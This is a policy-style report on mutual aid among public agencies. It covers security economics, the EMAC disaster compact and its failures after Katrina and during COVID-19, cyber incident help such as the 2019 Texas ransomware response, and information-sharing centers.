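Sometimes a group's protection depends on the member that does the least. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, called this the weakest-link rule, and Varian illustrates it with a city wall that fails at its lowest point. Agencies whose staff log in to one another's systems are in this position, since an intruder can pick the worst-protected account. In the opposite case, Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, only the greatest effort counts. Warnings are close to this case, because one agency that spots an attack early can alert the rest.

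Under the weakest-link rule, a member gains little by free riding, because doing less lowers its own protection. It also gains nothing by doing more than the least careful member. Varian finds that identical members can reach the best level for the group without outside help. When their costs differ, the member for whom security is most expensive sets the level, and a growing pool becomes less reliable as it takes in members with higher costs. The best level for the group depends on the average cost, so wealthier members would often do better to pay for the weakest member's security than to add to their own. Flat dues do not direct money to the weakest member.

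Later work supports the distinction between the weakest-link and best-shot rules, but not all of the optimism about the weakest-link case. In the experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989), participants free rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. In Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, each participant knows only its own costs, which is more realistic for a county of separate towns. Even the best equilibrium of their weakest-link model is inefficient.

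### When one member's intruder can reach the others

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) offers a related model of whether an agency should protect itself when an intruder can still get in through a neighbor. It assumes identical members who either buy protection or do not, and protection removes only the risk of a direct attack. In the paper's example, read here in dollars, a breach costs $1,000 and protection costs $185. An unprotected member has a 20% chance of a direct breach, and there is a 10% chance of catching one from an unprotected partner.

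If the partner buys protection, a member can pay $185 for its own and avoid an expected loss of $200, so it buys. If the partner does not, the member's expected costs are $285 with protection and $280 without, so it does not buy. Both members buying is stable, and so is neither buying, although each member's expected costs are $95 lower when both buy. The problem gets worse as a computer network grows, because one infected machine can endanger all the others. With the same numbers, a member gains from buying protection that nobody else has only if the price is below $180 in a network of two, about $77 in a network of ten, and a fraction of a cent in a network of a hundred.

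The figures for large networks are calculated as if protected members had no defense against attackers already inside the network. This is too pessimistic for agencies that keep their systems separate, as most water utilities do. The model fits best where a county, its towns and its schools share one network.

Where the interdependent security model does fit, it gives more reason to expect voluntary cooperation than the information-sharing model does. A town saves money if it stops sharing information, but it loses $15 if it drops its protection while all its neighbors have theirs. A pool could therefore require members to use a second login step, and they would have reason to comply as long as they trusted the others to do so. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004), a later and more general paper with the same main title, shows that persuading a small group to invest can sometimes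 bring in everyone else. This tipping cannot happen when the investment produces knowledge that others can use, because each new investor gives the rest less reason to pay. Signing up a few leading counties might therefore spread better logins through a shared network, but it would not get the other agencies to send reports to an information-sharing center.

Kunreuther and Heal treat the chance of an attack as fixed, but criminals choose their targets. Bono argues that one organization's defenses push attackers toward others, so organizations spend too much on protecting themselves and too little on shared detection. Bono has not formally derived this result, and the claim about overspending hardly applies to a town with no security budget, which is more likely to be where the attackers go next.

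## How do disaster mutual-aid compacts work, and where do they break?

A pool that can handle ordinary weeks still needs outside help when a crisis hits many members at once. Emergency managers have arranged such help for decades through mutual-aid compacts. The main one in the United States is the Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC), through which states send each other help. States sent about 66,000 people through EMAC after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, but paying for them took years. Aid through the compact shrank during COVID-19, when most states needed the same things at the same time.

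The Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC) grew out of Hurricane Andrew, which devastated southern Florida in 1992. Southern governors signed a regional compact the next year, opened it to every state in 1995 and won Congress's consent in 1996. All 50 states, the District of Columbia and four territories now belong, according to EMAC. The National Emergency Management Association (NEMA), which represents state emergency directors, administers the compact. Four people worked on it full-time in 2014, according to NEMA's *The Emergency Management Assistance Compact* (2014). FEMA paid about $2 million a year toward running it, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *In Natural Disasters, States Lend Each Other a Hand* (2017).

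### How a loan works

Suppose a hurricane floods a county's ambulance station and the county needs ten ambulances with crews. The county cannot ask another state itself. The compact's text, in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 104-321* (1996), covers only requests between the authorized representatives of two states, so the county turns to its state emergency management agency. If the state cannot find the ambulances within its own borders, the loan goes through six steps:

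1. The governor declares an emergency. Until then the state cannot receive help under the compact.
2. The state sends out a request. It has to give the kind of help, the number of people and amount of equipment, the likely length of the mission, and a place, time and contact for arrival. A phone call is enough to start if written confirmation follows within 30 days.
3. Other states ask the fire departments or ambulance services that own the vehicles whether they can spare them, and send offers with estimated costs.
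4. The requesting state accepts an offer, and the two states sign a Resource Support Agreement that fixes the crews, the mission and the estimated cost.
5. The crews travel, work under the direction of the receiving state and go home.
6. The crews' employers send records of their costs to their own state, which combines them into one claim. The receiving state pays the lending state, which pays the employers.

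A state with too few people to handle this paperwork can borrow an "A-Team" of two or more emergency managers from elsewhere, who match requests to offers. No state has to lend, and any state may hold back what it needs for its own protection.

### What the compact settles in advance

| Question | Answer in the compact |
|---|---|
| Can an out-of-state paramedic treat patients? | Yes. The home state's license counts, within limits that the receiving governor may set (Article V). |
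| Who answers for a mistake? | Helpers count as agents of the receiving state in lawsuits. They are not liable for acts in good faith, which excludes gross negligence, recklessness and willful misconduct (Article VI). |
| Who pays if a helper is hurt? | The home state, on the same terms as for an injury at home. It cannot claim the money back (Articles VIII and IX). |
| Who pays for the mission? | The receiving state, including for damaged equipment, unless the lender chooses to donate its help (Article IX). |
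| Who gives the orders? | The receiving state directs the work, but crews stay under their own leaders and have no power of arrest unless the receiving state grants it (Article IV). |

Without these answers, lawyers for two governments would have to work them out during the disaster. In 2004, California had not joined EMAC, so it had to negotiate a separate agreement with Florida before it could help after Hurricane Charley. It joined in September 2005, during the response to Katrina. New York took six days to join after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and its officials later said that membership had brought help sooner, according to GAO's *Emergency Management Assistance Compact* (2007), the main federal audit. The officials were giving their judgment, without a measurement of how many days the compact saves.

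A compact's clause is useful only if the local officials receiving outside help know about it. After Katrina, Mississippi health officials made an emergency medical team fill in extra license applications, although the compact already recognized the team's licenses.

The protections also fit government employees better than anyone else. Company staff and volunteers can usually be sent only if their own state has a way to make them its agents. In 2007, GAO counted 16 members whose in-state agreements let them send private-sector resources and 22 that could send volunteers. After Katrina, Indiana made private health workers temporary state employees so that it could send them. In a 2014 NEMA survey, only 6 of 43 states and territories reported a law that allowed them to send private or volunteer help.

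### Lending among towns and utilities

A town that needs help from the next county relies on agreements within its own state, and most of the general agreements are recent. Fewer than ten states had one before 2004, when NEMA published a model law, and 40 did by 2012. California's is decades older than any other. Its members can give help without expecting repayment, according to *Weaponizing mutual aid* (Greer, 2021).

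In-state agreements also increase the resources available through EMAC, because a state can lend a town's fire crew only if it has a legal way to call on that crew. Illinois, New York and Texas sent 1,663 local fire and hazardous-materials staff to Louisiana after Katrina, which GAO thought would probably have been impossible without such agreements.

Fire departments lend crews most routinely. Under automatic aid, a dispatcher sends crews from neighboring towns to a fire without anyone having to ask. Police forces have similar, sometimes informal, arrangements, according to *Mutual Aid* (Lynn, 2005), a guide for police chiefs. Lynn also says that on September 11, crews from farther out filled posts around New York City that local responders had left to join the rescue. But New York's fire department had rarely asked for outside help before that day and had no formal way to request or manage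 it, according to the department's review, which Greer quotes.

Water utilities have their own state-level compacts, called Water and Wastewater Agency Response Networks (WARNs). Public and private utilities sign one agreement that covers requests, pay and liability. A member can then ask another for a generator, a pump or a repair crew without waiting for the governor to declare an emergency. This suits small places, because a broken main can be a crisis for only one town. EMAC does not cover undeclared emergencies, and the National Governors Association has suggested a broader mechanism that would, according to Relias Media's *Easing barriers to states helping each other in emergencies*.

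Electric utilities lend each other line crews through regional groups of companies, and publicly owned and cooperative utilities have similar networks. Utilities often request crews before a storm arrives, based on the forecast. Hurricane Sandy cut power to more than 8.5 million customers in 2012, according to FEMA, and tens of thousands of workers from other utilities helped restore it. The utility that receives help pays for it, and a private utility can usually recover the cost from its customers later.

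Utilities can lend each other crews easily, partly because they use similar poles, wires and trucks and train their crews for the same work. A line crew from Ohio can therefore replace a pole in New Jersey. Incompatible equipment can hinder outside help, as it did in the 1904 Baltimore fire, when many crews that came by train from other cities found that their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. Storm damage is also visible, so the host can count its broken poles, say how many crews it needs and see when the job is finished. And because storms are regional, a utility two states away usually has crews to spare.

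Mutual aid fits water utilities less well. A visiting crew can repair a main much as it would at home, but it does not know how a particular treatment plant's controls are set.

### What went wrong after Katrina

Until 2004, states mostly used EMAC to borrow office staff. After the September 11 attacks, New York requested 26 emergency managers. Four hurricanes in Florida in 2004 drew about 2,500 people, and a year later Katrina and Rita drew 65,929 on 2,181 missions. They came from 48 states, the District of Columbia and two territories, and 46,503 belonged to the National Guard. On September 10, 2005, EMAC personnel made up more than half of the out-of-state personnel responding to Katrina. Estimates of the cost range from $829 million in NEMA's history to $840 million in Washington Technology's *Emergency management needs synchronicity* (2006). The Senate, the House and the White House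 commented favorably on the compact afterward.

These figures measure what states sent, which is easier to count than what the help achieved. Some of the help was idle for days. Louisiana repeatedly asked for "search and rescue" teams without saying whether it wanted helicopters or dogs, and clearing up such requests delayed some teams by three days or more. The first firefighters to reach New Orleans under EMAC had been promised food, lodging and transport but found none, and they waited at a staging area until they had located supplies themselves.

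Small agencies had the most trouble receiving help. County officials in southern Mississippi told GAO that they did not know teams from Florida and New York were coming and were unsure how to use them, so the teams spent critical time explaining EMAC to their hosts. About half of the state and local officials surveyed for Louisiana's review had not tried to use the compact because they had never heard of it or did not know how to ask for help.

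States that offered help were frustrated too. Two of them waited several days to learn whether Louisiana or another requesting state wanted their teams, and spent money on preparations that nobody would reimburse. Their officials said that next time they would be more hesitant to prepare before an agreement was signed, which would delay the help. Meanwhile, managers in the state operations centers tracked requests on sticky notes and notepads.

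The first independent review, after the 2004 storms, had already identified vague requests and poor tracking. Katrina hit before NEMA could do much about either problem. Over the following years, NEMA rewrote the request form to ask for specific skills and working conditions, moved the process online, and trained 844 people for A-Teams by July 2014. It also developed "mission-ready packages", which are prepared descriptions of a team's people, equipment, needs and daily cost, so a county ordering one does not have to describe what it wants from scratch. Some states also agreed on missions in advance with named partners. Florida arranged with North Carolina for aircraft to evacuate patients from the Florida Keys, so that it would not have to search for aircraft in an emergency.

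Other fixes spread slowly. FEMA had defined 120 standard resource types by late 2004, but in 2008, 19 of 52 states and territories said that at least half of what they could lend did not fit any of them. NEMA also designed a check-in point where arriving helpers could show credentials and hear a safety briefing, but only a few members had set one up by 2014.

### People who come without an invitation

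Self-deployment means going to a disaster before being asked. Greer recounts that so many responders and volunteers self-deployed on September 11 that they overwhelmed the organizers in New York. Lynn's guide opens with a speech in which the attorney general praised police officers who "got there any way you could", including a group from Michigan who drove a trailer of flashlights and water to the city and ended up searching rubble for evidence.

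The Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC) covers only help that one state has requested from another. People who turn up on their own mean well, but they may have no recognized license, no protection from lawsuits and no claim to expenses, and the host state does not know they are there. Even official helpers were hard to find in Florida in 2004, when coordinators could not warn scattered crews that the next hurricane was coming. The National Emergency Management Association (NEMA) attributes self-deployment partly to people not knowing about EMAC, and has responded mainly with training.

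### Who waits for the money

EMAC's rules in 2004 called for repayment within 30 days of the end of a mission, but after that year's storms, lenders waited ten months to be repaid in full. By June 2007, nearly two years after Katrina, Louisiana and Mississippi still owed about $119 million, or 57% of the bill for completed missions.

Both the states that sent help and the states that received it contributed to the delay in repayment. Louisiana wrote to 37 states in July 2006 because they still had not sent in their claims. The states that received help were short of cash and depended on federal disaster money. FEMA officials suggested that Louisiana seek a $70 million advance, and Louisiana used almost $25 million of it to repay states that had sent help. Mississippi's officials did not know that an advance could cover EMAC costs, and by mid-2007 the state had paid only 38% of the $113 million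 it owed.

Two National Guard missions show how much the source of funding affected the speed of repayment. Iowa sent a water purification unit to Mississippi under the compact's ordinary terms and waited nine months after the mission to be repaid. South Carolina's troops did a similar job in a status that the Defense Department funds directly, and the state was repaid within a month.

Waiting for reimbursement does the most damage to small agencies that lend staff. Virginia's state police delayed or canceled purchases of ammunition and uniforms while they were owed $1.8 million. If a town lent four employees for two weeks at $600 a day each in wages, overtime and travel, it would have to cover $33,600, about a third of a $100,000 security budget. State and local officials told GAO that the delays had made them reconsider how much help to offer in the future.

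One early change made this worse for towns. The revised manual dropped the 30-day rule and let a lending state delay paying its own local governments until the borrower had paid. This protects the state's budget but makes towns wait for their money. Later changes addressed the delay itself. NEMA adopted clearer rules on eligible costs in 2010, and in 2011 it added a way to track each claim and see where it had stalled.

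Borrowing help is easier on a small town's budget, at least under EMAC, because the state has to pay for it. Under a WARN agreement, the utility that asked for help has to pay, and a small one may have to do so long before any federal aid arrives, if the disaster qualifies for any.

### Sandy and the storms since

Sandy was the first big test of the fixes. Thirty-eight states sent 2,600 people over five months. New Jersey's A-Team included a reimbursement specialist, and the state paid the lending states within three weeks of receiving their claims. That is a large improvement, but the three weeks don't include the time it took for claims to arrive, and the deployment was about 4% of the size of Katrina's.

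Supply was still limited. *Supersized Storm*, from HMP Global Learning Network, reports that New Jersey asked for 75 ambulances before Hurricane Sandy and got 47, all from Indiana. Closer states may have been keeping theirs for the same storm. *After Action Review Hurricane Sandy* (2013), from NASEMSO, the association of state ambulance officials, reports that New York instead got ambulances through a standing federal contract, and that both states' emergency medical offices thought their arrangements had worked very well. Paying a contractor to be available can evidently replace borrowing, at least for vehicles that companies already operate.

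States have used the compact steadily since then. In 2024, 44 states sent 6,284 people on 290 missions in response to Hurricanes Helene and Milton, according to NEMA's *EMAC Committee* (2025). No deployment in these accounts comes close in size to the one in 2005, so nobody knows whether the new systems would work at that scale. States may have to rely on them more. FEMA's administrator told a House panel in November 2026 that he hoped to make significant changes and spoke of "stronger states", but gave no details, according to News From The States' *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes* (2026).

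### When every state needed the same things

In 2007, emergency managers gave GAO three reasons why EMAC would not work well in an influenza pandemic. States would hesitate to send people into a contaminated area, they would want to keep their staff in case the disease reached them, and they could not force anyone to go. Greer writes in a legal analysis that mutual aid assumes a disaster will not hit all partners at the same time and to the same extent.

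In 2020, COVID-19 led the president to declare an emergency in all 50 states for the first time, and states quickly learned to keep medical resources for themselves. CSG Midwest's *COVID-19 pandemic strained usual interstate resource sharing during emergencies* (2020) quotes NEMA's director, Trina Sheets, on keeping those resources "close to home". Nurses who crossed a state line also faced 14 days of quarantine on returning, so even a short loan could leave the lending state without that nurse for two extra weeks.

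Some lending continued. In early April, California lent ventilators to Illinois and a few other states that the virus had hit hard early on. It could do this because the outbreak reached states at different times and because ventilators, unlike staff, do not need to quarantine.

States sent more than 3,600 people through EMAC in 2020, including those who helped with wildfires, hurricanes and civil unrest (NEMA, 2024), compared with an average of about 7,250 a year over the previous four years. Demand had not fallen, since 2020 brought a record hurricane season and 22 billion-dollar disasters. In *Reliable Responders*, Sheets attributes the "reduced capacity" to quarantine rules and shortages of medical staff and protective equipment. The comparison is rough because the earlier average includes some unusually large storms.

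The main adaptation was remote help. NEMA circulated a draft order that governors could use to let out-of-state doctors and nurses treat patients by video, and EMAC now lists 911 call handling, mapping and data analysis among the virtual missions states can carry out for one another. Remote work avoids quarantine and travel, but it adds no doctors, so it helps only if some have time to spare.

### Conditions for successful lending

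Compacts worked when most of the following conditions held, and each can be checked against a cyber incident.

- Enough members are unharmed, and expect to stay that way, that they can spare the people others need.
- The borrower can describe the skills and equipment it wants precisely enough for a stranger to send the right team.
- The agreement already covers the helpers who would actually come, including private staff and volunteers, and applies to an emergency of that size.
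- Helpers can start work soon after arriving, because the equipment is familiar or someone local can show them around.
- Someone at the receiving agency knows that they are coming and has the authority to put them to work.
- Lenders can afford to wait for repayment, or a third party pays them promptly.
- Helpers can go home without carrying the danger back with them.

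## Can help be lent during a cyber incident?

Help can be lent during a cyber incident. In 2019 Texas helped 23 local governments at once, using state agencies, contractors and the National Guard (part-time troops whom a governor can call up) rather than neighboring towns. Agreements that let towns lend one another technicians also exist, but there is little public record of their use. It is harder for outsiders to help with a ransomware attack than with a flood, and attempts to make it easier have had mixed results.

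### Texas, August 2019

Early on Friday, August 16, 2019, ransomware locked computers at 23 local governments in Texas, most of them small and all customers of one technology contractor. Crawford (2020), who ran the Texas Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, described the response in *Statement Before the United States Senate Committee on Homeland Security*. The agency learned at 8:36 a.m. that the attack had hit eight governments, and eleven more reported within two hours. At about 10:30 it heard that one town had lost the computers that controlled its water supply. Shortly after 11:00 the governor declared a disaster, the first statewide one in Texas for a cyber event. By noon the state's emergency operations center was running around the clock, and at 2:30 p.m. it held a conference call with everyone who might be affected.

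The water system prompted the request to the governor, according to StateScoop's *How Texas used its disaster playbook after a huge ransomware attack*. Todd Kimbriel, the state's chief information officer, explained in StateTech's *NASCIO 2019* (2019) that the state's security chief could not legally have called on the Guard's cyber teams without the declaration.

The Guard did much of the on-site work, along with paid and volunteer staff from private companies. Texas A&M University's security team analyzed the malware and sent people into the field, state police copied evidence, and the emergency management agency handled logistics. The FBI investigated the crime. CISA helped with the malware analysis, but Crawford says confusion over its role and what it could offer led to early miscommunication. Mississippi's counties had the same trouble with out-of-state teams after Katrina.

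The state did not have enough people to go everywhere at once, so by noon on Saturday it had ranked the victims. *Troubling Times* (Bennett, 2019), a set of slides by the state's deputy security chief, lists two criteria for the ranking, complexity and safety. Teams reached the worst-hit sites within hours, and one drove more than ten hours to reach its town. Crawford told the Senate that responders had visited every site by Sunday night, but the agency's later review, *Texas-Sized Attack Gets Texas-Sized Response* (Texas Department of Information Resources, 2020), gives the date as Tuesday, August 20.

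The later date fits better with the account of a Guard member who reached his town on Monday. *An Inside View of a Ransomware Attack Response and Recovery* (Dzimiela and Jennex, 2023) describes a town of about 10,000 people whose government had 25 employees, fewer than 100 devices and a few servers, most of them running software from 2003 or 2008. Dzimiela's team of four spent the first day installing remote-access tools and collecting data for the specialists at the operations center. To rebuild the network, the team then wiped and reloaded the machines, carried each employee's files from desk to desk on a USB drive and set up new accounts with stronger passwords. The town had no proper backups, and most of its databases survived only because the ransomware skipped files that were in use.

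### How long recovery took

On August 23, one week after the attack, no site still needed the state's help. Bennett compares the state to firefighters who put out the fire and board up some windows but leave the owners to rebuild. About two weeks later, only a little more than half of the victims had resumed their usual operations, according to The Next Web's *Texas says no to ransom demand* (2019).

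A town's preparation made a large difference. Lubbock County isolated the attack and recovered within hours. The city of Borger, with fewer than 13,000 residents, had paid for off-site backups and restored most services within days. But its police department had kept its data locally and lost access to old incident reports. Two years later, officials still went looking for records that were no longer there, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Texas city coped after debilitating ransomware hack*. The police in Graham lost hundreds of body-camera videos.

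Nobody paid the $2.5 million ransom. The state's response cost about a tenth of that, or roughly $11,000 per victim, not counting what the towns spent on rebuilding, which can be much more. Bennett reports that Potter County, hit by ransomware earlier the same year, spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on overtime to re-enter data because its backups were poor.

### What the reviews credited

The Texas reviews credit preparation. A 2017 law required a statewide plan for cyber incidents, and the agencies involved had trained and practiced together. The technology agency and the Guard's parent department had spent two years working out agreements. Any local government could also use the state's contract with a security company without paying a retainer. The operations center contributed staff whom local officials already knew from hurricane responses.

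These reviews come from the agencies that ran the response, and Kimbriel graded it "A++". A better test is Jackson County, a Texas county of about 14,000 people that ransomware hit less than three months earlier. According to Sklar's (2020) *Jackson County Cyber Disaster 2019*, the attack came on May 28, the county asked for the Guard on June 3, and the two sides signed an agreement on June 9. Eight Guard members arrived the next day, 13 days after the attack. Bennett blames the contract for the delay, since it took almost a week. In August the state had people at every site within about four days.

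Paperwork explains only part of the difference, since Jackson County also took six days to ask for help. Still, Colorado had a similar delay in 2018, when ten days passed between an attack on its transportation department and an emergency declaration, according to Route Fifty's *Texas Chief Information Officer Shares Lessons Learned from Ransomware Attack* (2019). Texas also had some luck in August. The attacker's method was crude, and the victims' networks were nearly identical, so a solution found at one site usually worked at the next.

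### The National Guard in St. Paul

St. Paul, Minnesota, detected a cyberattack on Friday, July 25, 2025. The governor called in the National Guard the next Tuesday because the incident had "exceeded the city's response capacity", according to CBS News' *Gov. Walz activates Minnesota National Guard to aid St. Paul after cyberattack*. Star Tribune's *Why is the National Guard deployed for St. Paul cyberattack?* reports that the city had warned the Guard's cyber unit a day or two earlier and that the team arrived within hours of the formal request.

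The Minnesota National Guard team stayed for 17 days, according to Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack’s fallout* (2025). It supplemented the city's own staff, and the FBI and two private security companies were already investigating (MPR News, *Minnesota National Guard assists city of St. Paul after cyberattack*, 2025). The Guard helped with both the technical response and keeping services running, according to a presentation to legislators by the City of Saint Paul (2025). The city answered 911 calls without interruption and ran its payroll on time.

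St. Paul is a large city with a technology office, so a closer match for a small agency is the October 2026 incident in Nebraska, which disrupted phones in North Platte and Lincoln County and closed county offices. The governor also authorized cyber help from the Guard there (Topping, 2026, *Cyber incident closes offices, disrupts North Platte and Lincoln County phones*).

### Who can call for help

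The main arrangements for lending help differ most in who can set them in motion.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Who can call on it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Guard cyber units | Governor's order | A city or county, through the governor | 23 units nationwide in 2025 |
| Texas template agreement | State law on regional cybersecurity groups | A member's technology chief, by phone or in writing | Depends on who signs |
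| Utah agreement | Contract among local agencies | A member agency | 8 signers in April 2025, more than 25 expected |
| Electric utilities' cyber mutual assistance | Voluntary industry program | A member utility | Well over 100 members |
| State cyber corps | State law or response plan | Usually the affected body, through the state | Often fewer than 50 people |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | 2025 EU regulation | National authorities and EU bodies, not towns | Companies under contract |

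The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Framework for Mutual Aid Agreements for Security Incidents* (2021) contains a contract that regional groups can adapt. Its terms are much more favorable to borrowers than those of EMAC, which makes the receiving state pay for the mission. Each party is responsible for its own employees and pays them from its current revenue while they are on loan, and the borrower covers equipment and incidental costs. The accompanying guidance lists repayment of wages as an option that members could add. No member has to help, and any member can recall its staff at any time.

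Utah's agreement grew out of quarterly meetings of local technology staff, who saw that an agency in trouble was often left on its own. Joshua Ihrig, Provo's technology director, told Nielson (2025), in *Provo-inspired Information Technology Mutual Aid Agreement poised to be signed*, that without an agreement a technician who helped another city could face legal risk. Members lend staff free for the first 40 hours. If that applies to each lender, 25 members could supply 1,000 free hours, less than half of the more than 2,000 that the Guard and county contractors spent on Jackson County's recovery. That would help in the first days but would not be enough for a recovery of that size.

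Electric utilities set up their mutual aid program through the industry council that coordinates with the federal government on threats to the grid. Members sign a nondisclosure agreement and may turn down any request for help. The secrecy makes it easier for them to admit to an intrusion, but makes the program's use hard for outsiders to judge.

Under its Cyber Solidarity Act, the EU keeps a reserve of security companies, which it pays in advance to be available for serious incidents in critical sectors. A town has to request their help through its national authority. If nobody calls on the companies, the prepaid time goes to preparedness work such as testing. This partly solves the problem of paying people who are idle most weeks, although the reserve is too new to have much of a record.

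### The volunteer corps

Michigan created its Cyber Civilian Corps in 2013, and a later state law set its rules, including criminal background checks. Volunteers go only where the affected organization invites them. Ohio's governor signed a law for a similar reserve in 2019, and Wisconsin has response teams under a state strategy. Texas created its volunteer team through a 2021 law, according to the Texas Legislative Budget Board. Its members pass a fingerprint check, are reimbursed for travel and can decline any deployment, according to a presentation by the Texas Department of Public Safety. Louisiana formed a response team in 2017, and in 2019 its governor called up the team, National Guard experts and the state police under an emergency declaration.

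Lists of states with active corps differ on whether to include Maryland. Aspen Digital's *States Are Leading on Cyber Volunteering* (2025) includes it as one of six. But in February 2026 Maryland's legislature was still considering a bill to establish a corps, and the UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's *Testimony on SB183* (2026) lists Virginia instead. Sarah Powazek and Grace Menna worked on both documents, so the later one is probably a correction.

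The Berkeley testimony reports about 3,900 volunteers nationwide in 50 groups, serving around 500 organizations a year. Even if all 500 were local governments, which they are not, they would be about one in 180 of the country's local governments. The total also includes training and risk assessments, so the number of emergency deployments must be smaller.

### Why some have seldom been used

Minnesota formed its Guard cyber unit in 2017 but first called on it to restore services during the St. Paul incident, according to KSTP's *Here’s why the National Guard was called in to help* (2025). One reason is that the state activates the Guard in an emergency only when an incident exceeds what local and state government can handle and commercial help is not available. A public body with a fixed budget can meet the second condition fairly easily, but a mayor in the first hours of an attack may not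 know that.

Legal doubt is another reason. *Enhancing State and Local Cybersecurity Responses* (Bansemer, Rattray and Lee, 2021) found that when an incident affects a single municipality, questions about who pays for the Guard and what it may do can delay support. Most incidents affect a single victim, so the Guard is easiest to use in the rare weeks when many towns need help. Federal troops are harder to get. According to the National Governors Association's *State Cyber Asset Alignment and Organization*, another federal agency has to take the lead, and the request has to go to the Pentagon in writing. The lead agency normally has to reimburse the Defense Department.

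The helpers may also lack the skills a town needs. Bansemer and colleagues give the example of a town that needs its network rebuilt when the Guard unit specializes in simulated attacks. The volunteer corps have to win the trust of local officials, and Powazek and Menna acknowledge that the programs vary in quality.

The corps are also small. A state corps of 50 could put teams of four at 12 sites, about half as many as were attacked in Texas in August 2019.

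### Strangers on an unfamiliar network

Unlike a visiting line crew, Dzimiela's team depended on one town employee for every username and password, and for an explanation of anything unfamiliar. The software licenses had to come from the contractor, a one-person business that about 20 sites were calling at the same time. Dzimiela had the most server experience on the team, but came from a large organization where other people prepared the machines. Dzimiela got through parts of the job by searching the web.

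Texas has tried to fix this with a template and a checklist. The template suggests that members keep an inventory of their systems, network diagrams and a ranking of what to restore first. The Texas Division of Emergency Management's *Cybersecurity Incident Checklist* (2021) asks victims similar questions once an attack has begun, such as which firewall they use, and realistically accepts "unknown" as an answer. There is no good evidence yet that either document has shortened a recovery.

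It also helped that specialists at the operations center worked on many sites through the remote-access tools, so the people there did not have to be experts in everything. And because the contractor had set up every customer the same way, it could write its answers once and send them to everyone. Familiarity can come from working with the same people as well as from using the same equipment. Minnesota's Guard has met and trained regularly with the state's technology agency and the FBI since 2023, which may be why St. Paul knew whom to warn.

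### Evidence and private records

Helpers who can repair a county's network can usually also read its police files. The Texas template requires the borrower to keep helpers away from criminal justice records unless they have passed the required background check, and each helper signs a nondisclosure agreement. Vetting people before an incident works better than doing it during one. Texas had already vetted everyone under its standing contract, so they could start when called.

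Repair can also destroy evidence. Texas largely avoided this by collecting data before it rebuilt, which in Dzimiela's town took about a day. Someone had also unplugged a computer from the internet but left it running, which preserved its memory for investigators. They traced the attack to one person, whom prosecutors indicted in November 2021, according to Route Fifty's *Ransomware routed by fast-acting, info-sharing Texans* (2022).

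Protecting the investigation made it harder to warn others. Bennett says the state could share details with only a short list of trusted parties, and wanted a longer list. Crawford asked Congress for a better balance between catching criminals and warning their next targets.

### Victims who say nothing

Victims of a cyberattack can be harder to identify than counties flooded by a hurricane. In Texas, the attack had encrypted the contractor's client list, so state officials had to phone around to find the victims. One place told them it had not been hit, then admitted days later that it had. Crawford learned of 57 ransomware incidents at Texas public bodies in 2019 from news reports, partners and victims who came forward, because no law required local governments to report them. MS-ISAC often knew about a local incident and did not tell the state.

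After the 2019 attack, Texas began requiring cities and counties to report ransomware and data breaches within 48 hours. That deadline is too slow for a similar attack. In 2019 the state had found and ranked nearly all the victims within about 28 hours of the first call. The rule does oblige victims to report when they would otherwise stay silent, though a town cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. The San Francisco Bay Area tries to reassure victims instead. Under Bay Area UASI's *Bay Area Regional Cyber Incident Response Framework* (2020), the regional center warns other agencies about an incident without naming the victim. Neither Texas nor the Bay Area has published results showing whether more victims now come forward.

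### Insurers and contractors

An insured town may not be free to accept a neighbor's help. The Bay Area framework tells victims to call their insurer before the regional center. If the insurer then chooses its own responders, a visiting team may have little to do. Insurers and towns can also disagree about whether to pay a ransom. Dzimiela and Jennex cite reporting that insurers have found paying cheaper than a long recovery, while Texas officials had no intention of paying.

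Bansemer and colleagues point out that private responders can be stretched too thin when many clients need them at once. Texas addresses this with a standing contract that sets prices and response times, so local governments have a place in the queue before an attack. The contract was part of the 2019 response, but nobody has published how much of the work the contracted company did or whether it could have covered more than 23 sites. The simplest fix for insurance would be for towns to have their policies accept state teams in advance, but none of the agreements here requires this.

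### Lenders who may be next

A town whose neighbor has just been attacked has good reason to keep its technician at home. The same criminals may attack it next, and if the two towns use the same software, the technician has urgent patching to do. The Texas template handles this by making all aid optional, which may persuade nervous towns to sign but means that a borrower cannot count on getting help. Crawford's list of the organizations that responded in August 2019 includes no other town or county.

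An infected network can also damage helpers' equipment. When an FBI agent plugged a device into one of Jackson County's servers, the malware wiped the device. Remote work does not remove that risk, but it makes it easier for a lender to help without sending staff away. Congress approved a two-year pilot program for Guard units to help other states remotely, which Bansemer and colleagues hoped would also clear up some of the legal confusion.

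Helpers also cannot easily tell when it is safe to leave, because an intruder may still be hiding in a working network. Texas left detection software on the victims' computers for another 30 days in case the state had missed something.

The neighbors in Texas who did help provided a service rather than sending a technician. When the police in Graham lost the terminals in their cars, dispatchers at a sheriff's office that the attack had not hit ran record checks for them.

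## What does an information-sharing center give an agency with no analysts?

Information-sharing centers try to use what happened at one agency to prevent attacks on others, whereas Guard teams and volunteers mostly arrive after an attack has succeeded. An agency with no analysts benefits most from services that keep working after a single setup, such as blocking connections to malicious websites. Written warnings help it much less because someone has to act on them.

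### One warning, step by step

Suppose a county clerk opens a link in a fake invoice, and the computer connects to a website that installs malware. If the county belongs to MS-ISAC, the center for state and local governments, a warning could reach another member in four steps:

1. A sensor on the county's network records the connection and alerts the Center for Internet Security, whose analysts work around the clock. If the county has no sensor, the analysts learn of the attack only if someone there notices and reports it.
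2. An analyst decides that the website is malicious and notifies the county.
3. The analysts put the website's name on a block list. They also email members an alert that describes the invoice and recommends a patch for the flaw that the malware uses.
4. An hour later, an employee of a town in another state opens the same link. If the town uses the blocking service, the computer cannot reach the website. The town has the patch only if someone there read the alert and installed it.

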